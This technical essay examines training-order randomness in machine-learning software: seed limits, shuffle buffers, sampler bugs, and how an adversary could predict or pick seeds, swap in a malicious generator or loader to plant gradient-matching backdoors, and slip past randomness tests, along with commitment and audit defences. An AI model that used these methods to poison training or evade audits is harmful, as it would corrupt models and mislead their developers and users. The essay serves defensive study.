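| 6 | 5 | – | 5 |

Splitting this order into pairs gives the earlier epoch, (4,1) (6,3) (2,5). The algorithm includes every example exactly once whatever the remainders are, even if the generator is badly flawed.

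The choice is slightly uneven because each random number has 2³² possible values, which don't divide equally among 50,000 examples. Some examples are therefore about 0.001 per cent more likely than others to come first. The imbalance can reach about 5 per cent for lists approaching 215 million examples, and above that size PyTorch switches to 64-bit random numbers.

### How many orders a seed can reach

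A program can't produce more orders than it has seeds. In PyTorch 2.0.1, the CPU generator is the Mersenne Twister (MT19937), whose internal state is much larger than the seed. PyTorch stores a 64-bit seed, but the code in *MT19937RNGEngine.h* starts the generator from only the lowest 32 bits, so seeds 1 and 4,294,967,297 give the same shuffle.

| What varies | Number of starting points | Largest set whose orders could all occur |
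|---|---|---|
| 32-bit seed | 4.3 × 10⁹ | 12 examples |
| 64-bit seed | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 20 examples |
| Full state of the Mersenne Twister | 4 × 10⁶⁰⁰¹ | 2,080 examples |

The last column comes from comparing the number of starting points with factorials. Twelve examples have 479,001,600 possible orders, fewer than the 2³² possible 32-bit seeds, while thirteen have 6,227,020,800, which is more. The column gives upper limits, because several seeds can lead to the same order. If 32-bit seeds were assigned at random to the orders of twelve examples, each order would have about nine seeds on average, and about 61,000 orders would have none.

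CIFAR-10's 50,000 training photographs can be arranged in more than 10²¹³²³⁶ orders, and a 32-bit seed can produce only a negligible fraction of them. The main generator, which supplies the seed for every epoch, also starts from 32 bits, so a given program has at most 4.3 billion possible complete training histories, however many epochs it runs.

### Why so few orders are enough

The argument that follows is an original derivation, not a published result. It starts from the order term in Smith and colleagues' expansion. For each pair of batches *j* and *k*, let s_jk be +1 if *k* comes first and −1 if *j* does. The order term for one particular order then differs from its average over all orders by

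(η²/2) Σ_pairs s_jk (H_j g_k − H_k g_j)

This difference averages to zero over any collection of orders in which every batch comes before every other batch half the time. Just an order and its reverse meet that condition. To this level of approximation, a program can therefore produce the average effect of shuffling without being able to generate every order.

Matching the variance requires a stronger condition. Squaring the sum gives products of two s values, and each product involves at most four batches. Over all possible orders, such a product averages 0 if the two pairs share no batch and ±1/3 if they share one. A smaller collection of orders gives the same variance if every group of four batches appears equally often in each of its 24 relative orders.

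If PyTorch's seeds pick orders as though at random, 4.3 billion seeds together come very close to meeting both conditions. The share of seeds that put one given batch before another should typically differ from one half by about 0.000008. The share that put four given batches in a particular relative order should typically differ from 1/24 by about 0.000003.

Some plausible shortcuts fail. Suppose a program keeps one fixed list of 100 batches and starts each epoch at a random point in the list, wrapping around at the end. Every batch is equally likely to appear in every position, but batch 1 precedes batch 2 in 99 of the 100 possible epochs, so the average order term is wrong. Equal chances for every position are enough for the first-order effect of momentum or a falling learning rate to have the right average, but its variance also depends on the joint positions of pairs of batches.

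The derivation treats the division into batches as fixed and ignores higher powers of η. Regrouping the examples adds conditions of the same kind, such as how often two given examples share a batch. When small disturbances grow over long training, the expansion no longer predicts individual results. Even then, a generator unconnected to the data has no obvious way to favour some results over others.

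Training the same network many times with shuffles from different generators would test this directly, but no such comparison seems to have been published. *One RNG to Rule Them All* (Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi, 2026), a study of randomness in machine-learning software, has the nearest result. It compares an image network trained on CIFAR-10 using PyTorch's ordinary function for setting the starting weights with one trained using a version of that function secured by the paper's own tool. Accuracy was 21.09 and 21.37 per cent respectively. Each figure comes from a single run, both accuracies are very low, and the comparison concerns starting weights, not training order.

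### Shuffling within a buffer

Many large datasets don't fit in memory, so programs read them as a stream and shuffle only part of the stream at a time. Hugging Face's *Datasets documentation*, which covers a popular library for loading training data, illustrates this with a dataset of a million examples and a buffer of ten thousand. The program fills the buffer from the start of the file, picks one example at random for training and replaces it with the next one from the file. The default buffer holds only 1,000 examples.

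An example in this stream can move forward by at most 9,999 places. It can move back any distance, although on average it leaves the buffer after ten thousand draws. If the first half of the file comes from one source and the second half from another, the first 490,001 training examples all come from the first source, whatever the seed. Shuffling is supposed to prevent this sorted order, but here it mixes the two sources only near the boundary.

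The forum thread *How is Shuffle random* shows the effect of buffer size when shuffling the numbers 0 to 999 in TensorFlow, another training library. With a buffer of ten, the output begins 9, 1, 11, 4, 2, 13, and 0 comes out 33rd. With a buffer of 1,000, it begins 928, 834, 50, 642. A buffer of one leaves the order unchanged, and a full shuffle needs a buffer at least as large as the dataset, as the chip company Cerebras states in its documentation.

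The number of orders a shuffle buffer permits doesn't show how well it mixes the data. A buffer of ten thousand permits about 10 to the power of four million orders of a million examples, but none of them mixes the two halves of the file properly. Fully permuting the file with a 32-bit seed can produce only 4.3 billion orders, almost all of which are well mixed.

Loaders can reduce the problem by first rearranging larger pieces of the dataset. Hugging Face also shuffles the order of the shards, the separate files that make up a large dataset. MosaicML's Streaming library, which is used for large training runs, shuffles only if the user turns shuffling on, although MosaicML warns that unshuffled data can cause sudden jumps in the loss or make training diverge. With shuffling on, the library shuffles blocks of at least 262,144 examples by default. All of its randomness comes from one seed,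 which is 9176 unless the user changes it.

### Bugs that change the order

When training runs on several processors, each must take a different part of the same permutation. To give them all the same permutation, PyTorch's *Source code for torch.utils.data.distributed* seeds it with the user's seed (0 by default) plus the epoch number. The training program must pass the epoch number to the sampler by calling set_epoch. If it doesn't, every epoch uses the same order, and random reshuffling becomes a single shuffle without any error message. In *set_epoch for DistributedSampler*, the GitHub user ananyahjha93 reported being unable to find this call in the trainer of PyTorch Lightning, a library built on PyTorch, and asked its developers to check.

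Adding the seed to the epoch number also gives runs with nearby seeds many of the same permutations. In 100 epochs, a run with seed 0 uses permutations 0 to 99 and a run with seed 1 uses permutations 1 to 100, so the two runs share 99 permutations, one epoch apart. When results closely follow the most recent order, as the fairness gaps in Ganesh and colleagues' networks did, researchers who measure the spread between such runs are comparing runs that are less independent than they appear. Seeds spaced further apart than the number of epochs avoid the overlap.

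Another bug in PyTorch's ordinary sampler appears in version 1.7.1, which Debian's *sampler.py* preserves. The sampler seeded a new generator but didn't use it for the permutation. If the user hadn't supplied a generator, the random numbers came from the main one instead. The orders were still random, so the bug probably didn't harm learning. But PyTorch's fix, *Fixed the error of generator in the RandomSampler*, changed the order a given seed produces, so a researcher needs both the seed and the software version to reproduce an old run's order.

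### What an adversary can control

An adversary gains more power at each stage from the seed to the loader.

| Access | What it allows | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the seed | Predicting the order | Can't change it |
| Picks the seed | The best of the orders tried | About 32 bits of choice |
| Replaces the generator | Any permutation | Must know which example has which number |
| Replaces the loader | Any sequence, with repeats and omissions | Only the risk of detection |

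A 32-bit seed is hard to keep secret from anyone who can watch training. Suppose an observer sees the indices of the first three examples in an epoch on CIFAR-10. There are about 1.25 × 10¹⁴ possibilities for those three and only 4.3 × 10⁹ seeds, so a seed that matches is almost certainly the right one. The observer can try every seed on an ordinary computer and use the match to work out the rest of the epoch's order.

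An adversary who can predict the shuffle can also control the order of training examples if they can still rearrange the dataset. The shuffle permutes positions in a file, so someone who knows that position 31,407 will come last can put an example of their choice there. The developer should therefore fix the file before drawing the seed. By default, however, PyTorch's distributed sampler uses a seed of 0, so anyone who knows this and the number of examples can compute every epoch's order before the dataset is complete.

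### Choosing a favourable seed

A developer who can't arrange the data can still try many seeds and keep the best result. If results follow a normal distribution, the expected best of *N* grows slowly with *N*. The table applies this to Jordan's CIFAR-10 networks, whose accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.149 percentage points on the test set but only 0.033 on the underlying population of photographs.

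| Seeds tried | Expected best, in standard deviations above the mean | Gain on the test set (points) | Expected gain on new photographs (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 0.48 | 0.02 |
| 60,000 | 4.3 | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 0.72 | 0.04 |
| All 32-bit seeds | 6.3 | 0.94 | 0.05 |

The last column is small because only about 5 per cent of the variance on the test set reflects real differences between networks, so a developer keeps about 5 per cent of the apparent gain. Jordan's main set of 60,000 runs was in effect a seed scan about as large as the one in the second row, though he also varied the starting weights and augmentation. Choosing the best seed can raise a published score by more than half a point while hardly improving the model.

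Seed selection is more powerful when models of equal accuracy behave differently. McCoy and colleagues' fine-tuned language models performed almost equally well on ordinary sentences but not on the doctor-and-lawyer sentences. A developer could have kept the run that did best or worst on those sentences and published its seed. That seed would usually set the classifier's starting weights as well as the training order.

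Testing a seed normally takes a full training run, which makes searching thousands of seeds infeasible for large models. But if the adversary wants a property of the order itself, no training is needed, because the program can compute each shuffle without training on it. For example, the imagined credit model's opening of 20 rich men and poor women comes up in about one shuffle in a million. About 4,000 of the 32-bit seeds therefore produce it, and a search of roughly a million shuffles should find one.

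The final batches may be a better target, since they largely determined the fairness gap in Ganesh and colleagues' experiments. Suppose 8 per cent of the people in a dataset are high-earning women. The last ten batches of 128 then contain about 102 of them on average, with a standard deviation of about 10. Choosing the best of a million seeds would raise that number to about 150, or nearly 12 per cent of those batches. No one has tested whether this would noticeably change a model's fairness. A noticeable change would need a small network, a steady learning rate and an evaluation soon after those batches.

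A seed can't produce the most harmful orders from the previous section. A random shuffle of CIFAR-10 has less than a one in 10¹²⁶ chance of starting an epoch with 128 images of the same class. Among all 32-bit seeds, the longest run of one class at the start of an epoch is likely to be about ten images.

### Replacing the generator or the loader

Someone who replaces the generator can choose remainders that make the Fisher–Yates shuffle produce any order they want, and the limit on the number of orders no longer applies. The result is still a permutation, so this attack can reorder and regroup examples but can't repeat or omit them. It also needs information that a generator doesn't normally have, such as which examples have a high loss or which class each one belongs to.

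The loader handles the examples themselves, so a malicious loader can use the gradient-matching backdoors, which depend on choosing which examples appear. Shumailov and colleagues list other places where an attacker could hide such code, including the operating system's file handling, the disk and the software that fetches data in advance. They point out that SGD assumes random sampling but people rarely test or enforce this randomness.

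Attacks on random number generators have also happened outside machine learning. Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023), in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, recount how the US National Security Agency promoted a generator with a hidden weakness, and how the security company RSA made that generator the default in one of its products. The weakness helped the agency predict random numbers used in encryption. An attacker targeting training order would more often want to control the numbers than to predict them.

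### Generators in machine-learning software

Prabhu and colleagues surveyed the generators and default seeds of 13 frameworks and libraries and found no common practice. PyTorch uses the Mersenne Twister on CPUs and Philox on GPUs. PyTorch normally takes its seed from the operating system's randomness, but uses the system time on 32-bit Windows. JAX requires the user to supply every seed. Keras uses a fixed text string by default, and its TensorFlow version draws a seed between 1 and a billion, a range of slightly less than 30 bits.

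For a shuffle, these defaults mostly make the order easier to predict. They are more serious for differential privacy, which adds random noise during training to hide whether any one person's record was in the data. Someone who can reproduce the noise can subtract it. Prabhu and colleagues describe how this could work in TensorFlow Federated, where some of the noise depends on the server's start time. An attacker who knows that time to within ten seconds has only about ten million possible seeds to try at microsecond precision. Only two of the surveyed libraries, Opacus and Diffprivlib, offered a cryptographically secure generator, one whose output nobody can feasibly distinguish from true randomness. Opacus's generator had not been updated since 2021 and needed modification to work with current versions.

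Their remedy is RNGGuard, a tool that first searches a library's source code for every function that relies on random numbers, including PyTorch's permutation function. When a program runs, RNGGuard replaces those functions in memory. In static mode, it supplies a safely seeded generator wherever a call doesn't specify one and uses a cryptographically secure generator for privacy noise. In dynamic mode, it also runs statistical tests on samples of 100 numbers and warns the user if the result would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

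| One epoch of training on CIFAR-10 | Time in seconds |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training, without RNGGuard | 15 |
| Ordinary training, static mode | 22 |
| Ordinary training, dynamic mode | 132 |
| Private training, without RNGGuard | 55 |
| Private training, testing every sequence | 571 |
| Private training, testing in parallel | 374 |
| Private training, testing every tenth sequence in parallel | 108 |

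Static mode is practical for many projects, but the evaluation doesn't show that it protects training order. Prabhu and colleagues tried only one form of tampering, a change to the function that sets starting weights, and RNGGuard detected it. PyTorch's default sampler already passes a generator to the permutation function, so it is unclear whether the rule for calls without one would affect an ordinary shuffle. A run that uses a generator with a fresh random seed also can't be repeated unless the program records that seed.

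### What statistical tests miss

Dahiya and colleagues tested how well an altered generator can escape detection. Their experiments concern randomised smoothing, not training order. Randomised smoothing certifies that small changes to an input won't change a classifier's answer. It adds random noise to many copies of an image and uses the classifier's answers to calculate a radius within which the prediction should stay the same. The attack modified PCG64, the default generator of the numerical library NumPy, so that the noise no longer followed a normal distribution.

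One version cleared a single bit in each 64-bit number, which made all the noise positive. In a test on 500 CIFAR-10 images, counting only those whose prediction stayed the same, this inflated the certified radius by a factor of more than 1.5 for 28 per cent of images, and by a factor of up to 81. A standard test of normality detected the change immediately. A subtler version inflated the radius by a factor of more than 1.5 for only 7 per cent of images. With 5,000 samples, its p-value on the same test was 0.045, which passes at the 0.01 threshold that NIST, the US standards agency, recommends for its own tests but fails at the common threshold of 0.05.

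They also ran NIST's randomness tests, three of which detected every attack when given a million bits at a time. The two hardest attacks to detect mostly passed on samples of up to 100,000 bits, far more than the 100 bits NIST recommends as a minimum for those three tests. These results are better evidence for testing larger samples than for the claim that the tests can't detect the attacks.

In the same experiment, the Mersenne Twister failed most of the NIST tests and passed none of 1,000 checks for equal numbers of zeros and ones. Such a basic fault would be very surprising in such a widely used generator. The test files held 64-bit numbers, but this generator produces 32 bits at a time, so padding with zeros might explain the failure. This result therefore isn't good evidence that PyTorch's shuffles are biased.

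Passing even an ideal test of random numbers wouldn't establish that a shuffle is safe. A generator started from seed 0 can produce excellent random numbers that everyone can predict. PCG64 passed all the NIST tests, although Prabhu and colleagues class it as not cryptographically secure. They found similar limits in DeltaSiege, a tool that looks for privacy violations. With a safeguard against rounding attacks in place, the tool reported 36 violations in 60 runs using a secure generator and 32 in 60 using an insecure one.

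A randomness test that looks only at example numbers can miss a manipulated training order. If photographs are stored in no particular order, their numbers look random even after an attacker sorts them by loss. A useful test has to compare the order with the data. For 50,000 examples in random order, the correlation between position and any fixed property, such as loss under a reference model, is typically within about 0.0045 of zero. The most extreme 32-bit seed would reach about 0.028, which would stand out clearly, but only in a test of that property.

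### Proving which order a run used

A developer can commit to a seed by publishing a hash, a short fingerprint that others can check against the seed when the developer later reveals it. The hash should cover a long random string along with the seed, since otherwise anyone could recover a 32-bit seed by hashing all 4.3 billion possibilities. A commitment proves that the developer didn't switch seeds afterwards, but not that they tried only one, because they could have tried a thousand before publishing the hash. It also guarantees little unless the developer commits to the dataset, its arrangement and the training code at the same time.

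Several parties can prevent this kind of selection by choosing the seed together. Each party commits to a random number, then they all reveal their numbers and use the sum modulo 2³² as the seed. The seed is random if even one party chose at random and kept its number secret until the others had committed. Without the commitments, the last party to reveal its number could choose the total. Even with them, the last party can work out the seed, refuse to reveal its number, and get a second draw if the others start again. A rule fixed in advance can remove that advantage, for example by replacing the missing number with the result of a future public lottery.

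Neither method shows that the training program used the agreed seed. The developer has to record the order so that someone else can compare it with a recomputed shuffle. A list of example numbers for 64 epochs of CIFAR-10 takes only about 13 megabytes. But a malicious loader could record one order and deliver another, so the record should contain hashes of the batches that actually reach the training step. The checker also needs the software version, the number of processors and, for a streamed dataset, the shards and buffer size.

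An auditor can replay the training order exactly and still get different weights, because rounding on parallel processors can change them, as it did in Dufour and colleagues' image generators. If the weights differ slightly, the auditor can't immediately tell whether the order was wrong or the rounding differed.

Schemes for proving what data a model was trained on try to connect the training record to the finished model. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* describes a protocol that derives the seed from the dataset, but developers could get new seeds by making trivial changes to the data, such as removing one example. If they only want the order to have a certain property, they can check each variation without training a model, so the protection depends on how much computation each new seed takes. Deriving the seed from both the dataset's hash and a random number published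 only after the dataset is final would prevent this search.

A proof of this kind can show that particular data in a particular order plausibly led to particular weights, but not that the order was harmless, since a random draw can be unlucky. It also doesn't reveal bias in the data. The proof has to cover the data the network received after loading and augmentation. If it covers only the files on disk, an attacker can change the batches on their way to the network without touching the files or the seed.
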